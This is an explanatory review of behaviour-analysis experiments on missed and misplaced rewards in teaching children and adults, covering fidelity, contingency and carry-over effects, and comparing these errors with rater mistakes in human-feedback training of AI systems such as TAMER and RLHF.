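# How inconsistent and badly timed human rewards affect what people, animals and AI models learn

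## Teaching by reward, in the clinic and in AI training

Teaching by reward means changing what a learner does by controlling what comes after it. If a teacher praises a child for right answers, the child gives more of them, and if a trainer gives a dog food for sitting, the dog sits more often. Behavior analysis, the branch of psychology that grew out of B. F. Skinner's animal experiments, studies this kind of teaching and applies it in clinics and schools, often with autistic children. Computer scientists have since adapted it to train AI systems. People score or compare what a system produces, and a training procedure adjusts the system to produce more of what they rated highly. OpenAI used this kind of training to make ChatGPT.

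People who give rewards make mistakes both in the clinic and in AI training. A teacher may miss a right answer while looking down at a data sheet, and a paid rater may click on the worse of two texts. Behavior analysts have made such mistakes on purpose, at preset rates, to measure how they affect learning. How far their results apply to AI training depends on how similar the two kinds of teaching are.

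### A child, a picture and a reward

Discrete-trial teaching breaks a lesson into short, separate trials, each with an instruction, a response and a consequence. *Effects of Antecedent and Consequence Secondary Targets on Intraverbal Teaching* describes a typical trial for a child learning to name pictures. The experimenter shows a picture and waits 5 seconds. If the child gives the right name, the experimenter praises the child and repeats the name ("Good job! This is a plumber"). After a wrong name or silence, the experimenter points to the picture, says the right name, takes the picture away for 2 seconds and tries again, up to three times. Some procedures add a small item to the praise. In *Evaluating the use of programmed reinforcement in a correction procedure with children*, children with autism earned both for right answers, in sessions of 12 trials, four for each of three objects.

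Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent. Praise that doesn't change a child's answers is not reinforcement, however warmly the teacher means it. The same reward also doesn't work at all times. *Machine Psychology* notes that food may reinforce only a hungry learner. The paper describes Skinner's scheme of antecedent, behavior and consequence, which are also the three parts of a trial.

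A reward also has to depend on what the learner does. Psychologists call this dependence contingency and measure it by subtraction. *Impaired awareness of action-outcome contingency and causality during healthy ageing* gives the formula, which *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* calls the standard measure:

ΔP = P(O|A) − P(O|~A)

The first term is the probability of the outcome when the learner acts, and the second is its probability when the learner does not. In a naming lesson, the natural comparison is between right and wrong answers, so the contingency is the chance of reward after a right name minus the chance after a wrong one. A teacher who rewards every right name and no wrong name provides a contingency of 1. A teacher who praises every answer to keep the child cheerful provides a contingency of 0, and the praise does not help the child learn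 whether "plumber" or "pilot" is the right name. A negative contingency means that wrong answers are more likely to be rewarded than right ones.

### Counting a teacher's mistakes

Fidelity is the share of occasions on which a trainer does what the procedure prescribes; older papers call it treatment integrity. Hirst (2013), in *An Examination of the Effects of Feedback Accuracy on Academic Task Acquisition*, says the most common score is the number of steps carried out divided by the number prescribed. In an example from the IRIS Center at Vanderbilt University, a teacher correctly carries out three of the four steps in a plan for getting a boy to work at his seat, so the fidelity score is 3 / 4, or 75%. Scores vary widely. Of the first three psychology students in *Training University Psychology Students to Teach Multiple Skills to Children with Autism*, two began by carrying out 1% of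 the components of a discrete trial correctly and one began at 40%. After training, all three reached 96% or more.

A single percentage leaves out much about how a treatment is delivered. Hirst lists other dimensions that researchers have proposed, such as how well the teacher performs each step and how much of the treatment the learner receives. Hirst also cites work by Sanetti and Fallon in which the choice of measure could change the conclusion about whether a treatment had worked.

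The type of mistake the teacher makes may matter more to the learner. An omission error is withholding a reward the learner earned, as when the child says "plumber" and the teacher says nothing. A commission error is giving a reward the learner did not earn, as when the child says "pilot" and hears "Good job!" (Behavior analysts also use both words more broadly, for any prescribed step a trainer leaves out and any unprescribed step a trainer adds.) Omissions lower the first term of the contingency and commissions raise the second. Suppose one teacher misses a fifth of the earned rewards and never rewards an error, while another rewards every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. The contingency is 0.8 in both lessons. If learners do worse with one of these teachers, contingency alone cannot explain the difference.

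Inconsistent and badly timed rewards both occur in real lessons. *Collaborative Research Project*, a study of robot-assisted teaching for children with autism, found 48 failures to follow the procedure in 32 videos, or 1.5 per session. The most common were omitted rewards and omitted trials. Educators also gave some rewards before the child had done anything or after the child had failed. They knew they were in an experiment, so they may well make more errors in everyday lessons.

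### Making the mistakes on purpose

Counting errors in ordinary lessons does not show how they affect learning, because a teacher who forgets rewards may also be tired or have harder pupils. Experimenters avoid this problem by programming the errors, which means deciding in advance which rewards to withhold or misplace. Carroll, Kodak and Fisher (2013), in *An Evaluation of Programmed Treatment-Integrity Errors During Discrete-Trial Instruction*, identified common errors and tested the effect of programmed ones on children with autism. Few experiments compare several levels of fidelity. *A Review of Published Studies Involving Parametric Manipulations of Treatment Integrity* (2019) searched ten behavior-analytic journals through 2017 and found 19, in 13 articles. Experimenters had placed the errors in the consequence more often than in any other part of the procedure, and nearly half of the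 studies included both omissions and commissions. Combining the two is realistic, but it makes it unclear which type of error impaired learning.

Much of this work uses a single-case reversal design, in which the experimenter measures one person's behavior under one condition, switches to another, then switches back. If the behavior changes with each switch, the condition is the likely cause, even with only three or four participants. The design works well for behavior that rises and falls with its reward, such as shouting for attention. It works less well for teaching, because a child who has learned the word "plumber" does not unlearn it when the experimenter restores the earlier condition. Teaching experiments work better when they assign different error rates to different learners, or to different sets of words for the same learner.

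Computer tasks with undergraduates allow tighter control over error rates than any clinic can. O'Neill, Rey and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric evaluation of procedural fidelity level with combined errors during differential reinforcement*, used such a task with a reversal design. Adults, most of them psychology students, saw a screen with one black button, and clicking it stood in for problem behavior. At first, clicks earned points, at most one every 4 seconds. Then, without notice, the program switched to differential reinforcement, which rewards a wanted behavior, or the absence of an unwanted one, and withholds reward for the unwanted one. Participants now earned a point for every 2 seconds without a click, and a click earned nothing and restarted the 2-second count.

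That was the procedure at 100% fidelity. To lower it to 80%, the program drew a random whole number from 1 to 5 after each click and awarded a point if the number was 1. It also awarded points for only four in five of the intervals without a click. At 20% fidelity, four in five clicks earned a point, but only one in five intervals without a click did. When both errors occur at the same rate, the contingency, counted per opportunity, is twice the fidelity minus 1, which gives 0.6 at 80% fidelity, 0.2 at 60% and −0.2 at 40%. For most participants, the treatment reduced clicking at 60% fidelity and above but failed at 40% and 20%, so it stopped working roughly where the contingency became negative.

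The experiment shows that a known level of error can undo a treatment. The program presented each level once in each of two sessions, and most participants showed the effect both times. Whether the result applies more widely is less certain. Each treatment phase lasted three and a half minutes, the rewards were points with a cash prize for the top scorers, and participants had been warned in the instructions that the way to earn points might change. The team also excluded two people whose clicking did not fall even without errors, so the thresholds apply only to people for whom the error-free treatment worked. The order of treatment also mattered in an earlier experiment by Hronek and Kestner, which O'Neill and colleagues describe. People who first received the treatment without errors did better under later errors than people who began with the errors.

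In a computer task designed by Hirst, undergraduates learned to match shapes with arbitrary names. The words "Correct" and "Incorrect" on the screen were accurate 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, depending on the group. Everyone then received accurate feedback in a second phase, which made it possible to see whether the earlier feedback errors continued to impair learning after they stopped. Hirst followed this with a study at a preschool. Computer tasks are probably best used this way, to establish an effect under controlled conditions before looking for it in the learners of interest.

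### Rewarding a machine as it acts

Training on human feedback means adjusting an AI model so that it produces outputs people rate highly. When people give that feedback live, the training looks much like a lesson. Knox and Stone (2009) took the word "shaping" in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* from Skinner's work, where it means rewarding closer and closer approximations to the target behavior. In their system, TAMER, a person watches a software agent play a game and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent does not learn from the game's own score.

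At each step, the program checks whether the person has pressed a key since the last one. If so, it compares the press with the approval it had predicted for that move and adjusts its predictions to reduce the error. It then makes the move with the highest predicted approval. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, and by the third game their agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The best rival method cleared 5 by then, though some rivals cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. *Deep TAMER* (2017) applied the method to a bowling video game, where the agents overtook their trainers after 7 minutes of training and an expert player after 15.

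Knox and Stone designed TAMER to allow for imperfect trainers. It learns nothing when the trainer presses nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left. A press always comes slightly late, and in a fast game several moves have gone by, so TAMER divides the credit among the recent ones. Working out which earlier act a reward belongs to is called credit assignment. Knox and Stone also expected trainers to demand more as the agent improved, which would make human reward "a moving target", but they had not tested this. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MacGlashan and colleagues later supported this by showing that trainers judge an act against the learner's current level, so the same act can earn different feedback early and late in training.

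### Comparing outputs after the fact

Live teaching takes too much of people's time when a system needs thousands of hours of practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge recordings instead. Contractors watched two clips of an agent's behavior, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal, or said they could not compare them. The average judgment took 3 to 5 seconds. The researchers used these choices to fit a reward model, which predicts which output a person would prefer and can score new outputs. They assumed that the larger the gap between two predicted scores, the more likely a person is to pick the higher one (the Bradley-Terry formula). The agent then learned to maximize the predicted reward.

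People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest. A rater's mistake therefore affects the agent only through the reward model. The mistake may have little effect among hundreds of sound judgments, or the model may extend it to behavior that nobody judged. Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater error by leaving out pairs that a rater had marked as impossible to compare and by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

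Developers of language models adopted the same method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a model on example answers until it follows instructions. Raters then compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). Finally, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

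In either version, the judgment applies to a whole answer. A rater who dislikes one sentence can express that only by preferring the other answer, and the training procedure gets no information about which sentence the rater disliked.

Researchers use the word "offline" for this kind of training in two ways. It can mean that people judge outputs after the event. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it more narrowly, for training on a fixed set of comparisons, and calls training "online" when developers collect more comparisons along the way. Christiano and colleagues' training was online in this narrower sense, but offline in the first sense because their raters only saw recordings. Raters can correct the effects of an earlier mistake only if developers keep collecting comparisons.

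Human feedback is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes a newer kind of training that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics, and uses human preferences mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Raters have no set of correct answers to consult when they judge those qualities.

### Four pairs to test

Each common error that teachers make has a plausible counterpart among raters. The likeness could be superficial. A child, for example, notices when an expected reward doesn't come, but a pair of responses that a rater skips never enters the data. The comparisons in the table below are therefore hypotheses, and the last column gives a prediction for each that evidence could contradict.

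| Teacher's error | Nearest counterpart among raters | What the pairing predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Missed reward: a right answer earns nothing | Skipped item: the rater gives no judgment | Both slow learning more than they misdirect it |
| Wrong reward: a wrong answer earns praise | Flipped label: the rater marks the worse output as better | Both strengthen the wrong behavior, and do more harm per error than missed rewards or skipped items |
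| Late reward: praise arrives after the child has moved on | Late key press in live training, or one score for a whole answer | Both give credit to acts that did not earn it |
| Changing standard: the teacher accepts today what earned nothing last week | Rater drift: the rater's standard shifts gradually over a long job | Both leave the learner with a blend of standards that nobody intended |

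## Withheld and misplaced rewards while a skill is being taught

Before Carroll and colleagues introduced any errors on purpose, they watched teachers and classroom assistants run discrete trials in schools. The step that staff most often got wrong was handing over an item after a right answer. The next two were giving the prompt (help that brings out the right answer) and giving the instruction only once, according to Jenkins, Hirst and DiGennaro Reed (2014) in *The Effects of Discrete-Trial Training Commission Errors on Learner Outcomes*.

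Carroll and colleagues then made these three errors on purpose while teaching children with autism, all together in one experiment and one at a time in another. The children either did not master a skill or needed many more sessions to do so. Carroll and colleagues suspected that the errors do more harm together than separately, though some children may have had harder material.

Jenkins and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the school observers also counted items that staff handed over after wrong answers. Teachers do reward some mistakes, as the robot-assisted lessons showed, but it is unknown how often they do so in ordinary classrooms.

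### What each error does to the contingency

When a teacher withholds earned rewards and gives unearned ones at the same rate, as in the clicking experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, the contingency is twice the accuracy minus 1. Feedback that is 75% accurate therefore halves the contingency, to 0.5. At 50% accuracy the contingency is zero, and at 25% it is −0.5.

Many experiments deliberately introduce only one kind of error, which reduces contingency half as much as introducing both kinds at the same rate. In the table, e is the error rate.

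| Errors | Chance of reward after a right answer | Chance of reward after a wrong answer | Contingency | Contingency when e is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions and commissions | 1 − e | e | 1 − 2e | 0 |
| Omissions only | 1 − e | 0 | 1 − e | 0.5 |
| Commissions only | 1 | e | 1 − e | 0.5 |

Feedback with "50% errors" may carry no information, or it may still favor the right answer two to one. Errors of only one kind, whether withheld or misplaced rewards, can eliminate the contingency between right answers and reward but cannot reverse it.

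### Withholding rewards only

The mildest effects come from an experiment that only withheld rewards. Owsiany (2017), in *An Evaluation of the Effects of Treatment Integrity Errors on Skill Acquisition*, taught two children with autism and rewarded 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their right answers, depending on the skill. Both children learned the skills at every level. They had also learned at every level in an earlier experiment that varied how often a prompt followed a wrong answer.

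This is understandable because only right answers are ever rewarded, so the contingency at 25% is still 0.25. A child rewarded once for pointing at the right picture has received true information, even if the next three right answers earn nothing. However, Carroll and colleagues had found that errors in a similar procedure were harmful. Owsiany's thesis, which Carroll supervised, calls its results "partially inconsistent" with earlier research.

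Owsiany's result comes from two children, each compared with himself or herself. Such a comparison can be convincing about those children, but it is a poor way to find out how many others would respond the same way. Even if withheld rewards harmed three children in four, both children in a randomly chosen pair would be unharmed about one time in 16. The result therefore rules out little more than the claim that withheld rewards always impair learning.

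Another result that doesn't fit comes from *Effects of Commission Errors During Prompting on Skill Acquisition and Maintenance*, in which Mutchler (2025) taught college students made-up names for pictures and gave wrong prompts on up to 75% of occasions. Some students saw the right name with its letters in the wrong order, and others saw the name of a different picture. The error rate made no detectable difference to learning in either group. A wrong prompt is misleading help, not a misplaced reward, so the finding doesn't show that adults learn equally well when wrong answers are praised.

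### Rewarding wrong answers only

Rewarding wrong answers, called a commission error, seems to do more harm than withholding rewards for right ones. In *A Parametric Analysis of Errors of Commission During Discrete-Trial Training*, DiGennaro Reed, Reed and colleagues (2011) taught three boys with autism to pick out nonsense shapes by name. The teacher rewarded no wrong answers for one shape, half of them for another, and all of them for a third. Every boy did best with the shape for which no wrong answers were rewarded. For two of the three, rewarding half of the wrong answers was as harmful as rewarding all of them. According to Hirst, the third boy was right about 50% of the time when half of his wrong answers were rewarded and about 10% of the time when all of them were.

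Poor learning is unsurprising when every answer earns praise and a token, because the contingency is zero. It is harder to explain in the middle condition, where the contingency is 0.5. A boy who tried both answers a few times would have found that the right one was always rewarded and the wrong one was rewarded half the time. But a child has to try the right answer to find this out, and one who starts with a wrong shape and is rewarded for it every other time has little reason to try another.

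Jenkins and colleagues repeated the experiment with four boys with autism, aged 3 to 7, and their results fit this explanation. In each trial, the experimenter showed the boy three shapes and asked for one by its nonsense name. Each session had 10 trials for each of the three target shapes. A boy had mastered a shape when he was right at least 80% of the time in two consecutive sessions. In a later phase, the experimenter stopped making errors, to test whether the earlier errors had lasting effects. The table gives the number of sessions each boy needed.

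| Boy | 0% of wrong answers earn reward | 50% earn reward | 100% earn reward | After the errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caleb | 4 | 7 | Not in 10 | 19 for the 100% shape |
| Donovan | 3 | 3 | 2 | Had already mastered all three |
| Elin | 21 | Not in 33 | Not in 33 | 2 for the 50% shape, 6 for the 100% shape |
| Felix | 7 | Not in 15 | Not in 15 | 11 for the 50% shape, 8 for the 100% shape |

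Donovan seems to have been lucky to answer the first trial for each shape correctly in his second session with feedback. The teacher made errors only after wrong answers, so he was rewarded every time he repeated those correct answers. Jenkins and colleagues also note that he had the highest score of the four on a test of cognitive ability, so luck may not fully explain his results. Felix did worse than chance with the 50% shape. He was right on only 14% of trials, when guessing among three shapes would have given about 33%.

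The experiment's design makes the errors look more harmful than misplaced praise alone would be, because wrong answers that earned a reward were not corrected. After an unrewarded wrong answer, the experimenter pointed to the right shape and, if necessary, guided the boy's hand to it. In the 100% condition, therefore, nobody ever showed the boy the right shape. Jenkins and colleagues did this deliberately, because a teacher who has just praised an answer is unlikely to correct it. This makes the experiment realistic, but it leaves open how much of the harm came from the reward and how much from the missing correction.

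Two student theses tested seven more children. Matthews (2016), in *A Further Analysis of Commission Errors during Discrete Trial Training*, tested three children with autism, aged about 3, at fidelity levels of 100%, 75%, 50% and 25%. All three learned fastest without teaching errors and more slowly at 25%. De Fazio (2017), in *Effects of Errors of Commission on Student Performance During Discrete Trial Tasks*, added a level of 80%, which is closer to what a classroom might achieve. Two of the four students learned less as the errors increased, and the other two showed no consistent pattern.

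Across these four experiments, 11 of 14 children did worse when wrong answers earned rewards. The count is rough because the tasks and measures differed, but it suggests that commission errors harm most children of this kind and that a minority are unaffected, for reasons nobody has identified. Comparing these children with Owsiany's two also suggests that commission errors are worse than omission errors at the same rate. That is harder to judge, because none of these experiments gave the same children both kinds of error separately and at matched rates.

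### Feedback that errs in both directions

Hirst's shape-naming task had larger groups and both kinds of feedback error. The 64 undergraduates completed 500 trials, choosing among five names each time, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. One group of 16 received accurate feedback throughout. The other three groups received some incorrect feedback until a point between trial 160 and trial 300. Hirst counted the task as mastered after 15 correct answers in a row.

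| Accuracy in the first phase | Contingency | Mastered before errors stopped | Mastered afterwards | Never mastered | Average trials to mastery after errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 54 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 102 |
| 25% | −0.5 | 0 | 14 | 2 | 136 |

Nobody should expect mastery when feedback is 50% accurate, because it then has no connection with the answer. At 75% accuracy, mastery was possible. With five names to choose from, the odds that a given name is right start at 1 to 4. Each "Correct" triples those odds, because it is three times as likely to follow a right answer (75%) as a wrong one (25%). Each "Incorrect" divides them by three. Once a name has received four more "Corrects" than "Incorrects", its odds are 81 to 4, or a probability of about 95%. A right name gains one net "Correct" every two trials on average, so this takes about eight trials.

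Participants saw each shape at least 32 times before the feedback errors stopped. That was more than enough for a learner who knew the error rate and kept count, even after some trials spent on wrong names. Yet 12 of the 16 people in the 75% group did not master the task in that phase. The instructions had not warned them that the feedback could be wrong, and someone who trusts every message will drop a right name the first time "Incorrect" appears under it. The errors also made the test of mastery harder, because participants had to give 15 right answers in a row even though about four of those would have been marked "Incorrect".

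Feedback that is wrong three times in four, as it was for the 25% group, contains as much information as feedback that is right three times in four, because a learner can read "Incorrect" as "Correct" and vice versa. If right and wrong answers are equally common, each message carries about 0.19 bits of information at either level, compared with 1 bit for fully accurate feedback. The 25% group would have learned as well as the 75% group if Hirst's participants had inverted the messages.

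Nobody in the 25% group mastered the task while the errors lasted, and most scored no better than guessing. A statistical test found a clear difference between this group and the 75% group in how fast right answers accumulated, but no clear difference between this group and the 50% group.

Some people in the 25% group learned wrong names. Hirst found 14 cases, out of a possible 80 (16 people with five shapes each), in which a participant gave a shape the same wrong name on more than half of its trials. The 50% group had four such cases. One participant in the 25% group answered "bifdo" 90% of the time to a shape whose name was "zitaaf". The feedback encouraged this, because a wrong name earned "Correct" on three trials in four.

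Most participants in the 25% group did not settle on any one wrong name, and the contingencies may also explain this. Every wrong name was equally likely to be marked "Correct", so sticking to one had no advantage. A participant who moved among them at random would see "Correct" most of the time and have no reason to change.

The participants saw the ordinary words "Correct" and "Incorrect", with no warning, and took them at face value. People might invert feedback if it came as red and blue lights instead of words they have known since childhood, but Hirst did not test this.

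The follow-up at a Montessori preschool used more natural material. Four children learned to find a country on a map of Asia, an insect among other insects, a river in Europe and a moon of Jupiter. The experimenter gave each child one task at each level of accuracy and rotated which task went with which level. Children were supposed to get praise and a token for a right answer, and a neutral phrase such as "Nice try" for a wrong one.

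While the errors lasted, each child mastered only the task with fully accurate feedback, and not even the one with 75% accurate feedback. Hirst takes this as a sign that young children may be more sensitive to errors than undergraduates, but the evidence is thin, because mastery required 10 right answers in a row and two of the children had only about 15 trials on each task before the errors stopped. The tendency to learn a specific wrong answer was clearer. In the task with 25% accurate feedback, one child picked the Dnieper on 64% of trials when asked for the Danube.

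Another child got stuck on the task for which her feedback was fully accurate. She gave the same wrong answer for more than 100 trials and heard "Nice try" each time. The experimenter then changed the phrase to "No, that's not it. Maybe try picking a different one next time." She mastered the task 40 trials later. The experimenter had counted "Nice try" as accurate feedback for a wrong answer, but the child apparently didn't take the friendly, neutral remark to mean that she was wrong.

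### How accurate is accurate enough?

Teachers can't be perfect, so Bergmann (2018), in *Establishing Quality Standards for Applied Behavior Analytic Skill-Acquisition Interventions*, tested how many errors most learners tolerate. Bergmann randomly assigned undergraduates to error rates from 0% to 50%, and a computer program gave the wrong consequences on that share of trials. When errors occurred on no more than 15% of trials, more than 80% of participants learned the task, and most were not slowed down. Bergmann, Kodak and Harman (2021) later published the work as a journal article, *When do errors in reinforcer delivery affect learning*.

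An accuracy of 85%, which gives a contingency of 0.7, is a useful threshold and slightly higher than the 80% that staff trainers often accept as good enough. It doesn't guarantee learning, though, since up to a fifth of the participants at or above it may have failed to learn.

The limited evidence from children is less reassuring than the evidence from undergraduates. Bergmann, Kodak and LeBlanc (2017), in *Effects of Programmed Errors of Omission and Commission During Auditory-Visual Conditional Discrimination*, taught typically developing children to match what they heard to what they saw. Programmed errors on 17% to 18% of trials, only slightly more than the undergraduates tolerated, made teaching less efficient. In a second experiment, with errors on 20% to 30% of trials, one of the two children learned more slowly and the other failed to learn. The contingency in that experiment was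 between 0.4 and 0.6, about the same as in Hirst's 75% group.

*A large scale analysis of the impact of trial type* (2020) compared high and low fidelity in 166 college students and found that low fidelity significantly impaired learning. This agrees with the general finding of the smaller studies, but doesn't confirm the threshold. The experiment also compared two ways of ordering the trials, and one led to better learning than the other, but neither prevented the errors from impairing learning.

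The effect of a given error rate in feedback depends on how many alternatives the learner has, whether anyone supplies corrections, and whether the learner finds the right answer early, so there is no reason to expect one rate to be safe in every case. Donovan would have learned at almost any error rate, while the Dnieper child might have needed near-perfect feedback.

### What remains after the errors stop

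If bad feedback only wastes time, a learner who later gets good feedback should then learn as fast as a beginner. If bad feedback also teaches something false, the learner will take longer because they have to unlearn it. Behavior analysts call this extra delay a carry-over effect.

Hirst reports that undergraduates who had received worse feedback took longer to master the task after the feedback improved. But some of that delay is the time it takes to learn five names. The 50% group had received no useful information about any shape, so they were close to beginners when the feedback improved. The comparison group had received accurate feedback from the start and was by then at least 160 trials ahead. That head start would produce a difference between the groups even if the errors had no lasting effect.

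Comparing the 25% and 50% groups is more informative, because neither had learned the task. The 25% group then took longer to learn it on average (136 trials against 102), as expected if some of its members had wrong names to unlearn. But the difference is not statistically reliable, and more people in the 25% group eventually learned the task.

The preschool data allow a better test because each child also learned one task with accurate feedback from the beginning. One child needed 14 trials for that task. After the feedback errors stopped, the same child mastered the tasks that had been at 75%, 50% and 25% accuracy in 11, 23 and 14 trials. Another child needed 11 trials with accurate feedback, then 10, 34 and 19 for the other tasks. Some of these tasks took longer than the one taught accurately and others did not, with no clear pattern across accuracy levels. The child who had been stuck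 on "Nice try" mastered her three remaining tasks in 63 to 68 trials, far fewer than she had needed for the task with accurate feedback from the beginning.

Jenkins and colleagues also found mixed results. Of the three boys who went on to error-free teaching, Caleb showed the clearest lasting effect of the earlier errors. He needed 19 sessions to master the shape for which every wrong answer had been rewarded, against 4 for the shape taught correctly from the start. Felix took slightly longer than expected with one shape. Elin took 2 and 6 sessions for the shapes taught with errors, after 21 for the one taught without, so what he learned during the errors helped him more than it hindered him. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, every child who moved on to error-free teaching improved, though two showed slight delays.

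In Hirst's explanation, people turn feedback into rules ("this shape is bifdo") and keep following them after the feedback has changed. A person with a firm rule stops trying alternatives and so never sees the evidence against it. One of the preschool children deliberately broke this pattern. He announced that he would try every answer until he got them right, worked across each page from right to left, and soon mastered all three remaining tasks.

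This would explain why carry-over varies so much. It depends on whether the learner formed a wrong rule and on how soon something prompts the learner to search again. Most of these learners recovered quickly, but none had been taught badly for more than a few weeks or months. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a child who is taught badly for years may not recover so easily.

### Errors after mastery

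A learner who already knows the right answer can recognize wrong feedback more easily than a beginner can. Two recent experiments tested how well this ability protects adults from such feedback. Jones (2026), in *A translational approach to investigating the effects of consequence-based procedural fidelity errors*, looked at errors such as praise for a wrong answer after people had mastered a task. In *A Parametric Analysis of Procedural Fidelity Errors Following Mastery of a Task*, college students completed 250 matching trials without programmed errors, then 250 more at a fidelity of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on their group.

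On average, students whose feedback had higher fidelity in the second half performed better, so knowing the answer was not enough to make people ignore the feedback. At 20% fidelity the contingency is −0.6, and a student who wants to see "Correct" as often as possible does best by answering wrongly. If accuracy falls at that level, the student may have forgotten the answers or may have noticed the change and begun answering wrongly on purpose, and a teacher could not tell which from the answers alone.

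Here too, averages hide differences between individuals. When reward errors begin after mastery, some undergraduates get worse immediately and stay worse, while others get worse and then recover. Some get worse only after a long time, and a few are unaffected.

Hirst retested the preschool children after a break to see whether errors in feedback during teaching make a skill easier to forget, even if the learner eventually masters it. Forgetting had no consistent relation to the earlier error rate. One child had forgotten the task taught with 50% accurate feedback, and another did worst on the task taught at 75%. A third child, tested after four weeks, got the 25% task right three times and then wrong three times. The river task was the one that children tended to forget when its feedback had contained errors, and Hirst suspects that it was harder than the others to begin with.

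## Misplaced rewards when an unwanted behavior competes

Problem behavior has often earned rewards for months or years before anyone treats it, whereas a child who calls a plumber a pilot has usually gained nothing from that mistake before. For example, a boy may shout in class because shouting brings the teacher to his desk. To reduce the shouting, the teacher has to stop rewarding it and reward something else. Each time the teacher rewards shouting by mistake, the boy has another reason to shout.

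Behavior analysts do this with differential reinforcement, which has two common forms. In differential reinforcement of alternative behavior, the teacher rewards a specific replacement behavior. She comes when the boy raises his hand and ignores him when he shouts. In differential reinforcement of other behavior, she might praise him after every five minutes without a shout and restart the clock whenever he shouts. O'Neill and colleagues point out that rewarding the absence of a behavior is hard to do well. A raised hand reminds the teacher to respond, but nothing happens at the end of five quiet minutes, so she has to watch a timer and the boy at the same time.

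A misplaced reward here always follows the one behavior the teacher is trying to reduce, whereas misplaced praise in a naming lesson can follow any of several wrong words. The misplaced rewards also make the treatment hard to distinguish from the period before it, because shouting still sometimes brings the teacher over.

### Missed points and misplaced points

St. Peter Pipkin, Vollmer and Sloman (2010) compared the two errors in an experiment that Jones (2021) describes in detail in *Effects of Blended Integrity Failures on Reinforcement-Based Interventions*. College students earned points by clicking on circles on a computer screen. Clicks on one circle represented problem behavior, and at first each of them earned a point. During treatment, only clicks on the other circle were supposed to earn points. The researchers lowered the fidelity of this treatment to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% by withholding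 earned points, giving points for clicks on the first circle, or doing both.

When the researchers only withheld points, students rarely clicked on the old circle at any level, even when just one click in five on the new circle earned anything. When the researchers gave points for the old circle, whether or not they also withheld points, the treatment still worked at 60% fidelity and above, but at 40% and 20% students clicked mostly on the old circle. The researchers then found similar results with two people with disabilities who had problem behavior at school.

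Most of this follows from how often each circle earned points. With omissions alone, the old circle never earned a point, so the new one was better however rarely it did. With both errors at 40% fidelity, clicking the new circle earned a point 40% of the time and clicking the old one 60%, so going back to the old circle was sensible.

When misplaced points were the only error, students preferred the old circle even though it gave points only 60% or 80% of the time and the new one still gave them every time. How often each circle gave points therefore doesn't explain the preference. Like the boys in the experiment by DiGennaro Reed and colleagues, the students may have kept earning often enough not to try the alternative.

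Missed rewards can also do some harm. In *Resurgence During Treatment Challenges*, Marsteller and St. Peter (2012) gave three undergraduates points for clicking a black circle, then for clicking a red one instead, and later for only 70% of clicks on the red one. All three then clicked the black circle again, though it earned no points, but only a few scattered times and never in the last 5 minutes of the 15-minute phase. They went back to it more often when neither circle earned points. Marsteller and St. Peter then found much the same in a 7-year-old boy with autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, whose problem behavior got him out of social interaction.

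Marsteller and St. Peter describe a study by Volkert and colleagues in which problem behavior returned in all three children after therapists abruptly switched from rewarding every appropriate request to rewarding every twelfth. The effect was larger than the one St. Peter Pipkin and colleagues found when they cut rewards to one in five. The deeper cut could explain the difference, but so could the participants, who were children in treatment instead of students at a computer.

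Omissions could be more dangerous when the unwanted behavior earns something by design. Glover, in *A Translational Model of Treatment Integrity Failures During Differential Reinforcement Without Extinction*, notes that withholding all reward for problem behavior isn't always feasible, because of possible side effects. A therapist may then reward both the problem behavior and a preferred alternative, but give more for the alternative. Suppose a polite request earns two minutes with a toy and a shout earns one. If the therapist misses more than half of the requests, shouting earns more on average, even if the therapist makes no commission errors.

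### What clicking and waiting were worth

O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, in which adults earned points for not clicking a button, makes it possible to calculate the payoff exactly. Let f be the fidelity as a fraction. A person who never clicks completes an interval every 2 seconds and receives a point for it with chance f, which comes to f/2 points per second. A person who clicks r times per second, quickly enough to leave no 2-second gap, receives a point for each click with chance 1 − f, which comes to r(1 − f) points per second. Clicking pays better than waiting when

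r > f / (2(1 − f))

The table compares this rate with what the 11 adults did. O'Neill and colleagues counted a treatment phase as successful if clicking, averaged over the whole phase, was at least 80% lower than in the phase before it.

| Fidelity | Points per minute for never clicking | Points per minute for one click per second | Click rate above which clicking pays better | Successful phases |
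|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 0 | None | 14 of 22 |
| 80% | 24 | 12 | 2 per second | 17 of 22 |
| 60% | 18 | 24 | 0.75 per second | 13 of 21 |
| 40% | 12 | 36 | 0.33 per second | 7 of 20 |
| 20% | 6 | 48 | 0.125 per second | 2 of 22 |

The button vanished for about 0.3 seconds after each click and reappeared somewhere else. Clicking twice per second would leave about 0.2 seconds to find and reach it, a pace hardly anyone could sustain, so at 80% fidelity waiting was the better choice for practically everyone. At 60%, an easy pace of one click every 1.3 seconds was enough to make clicking better.

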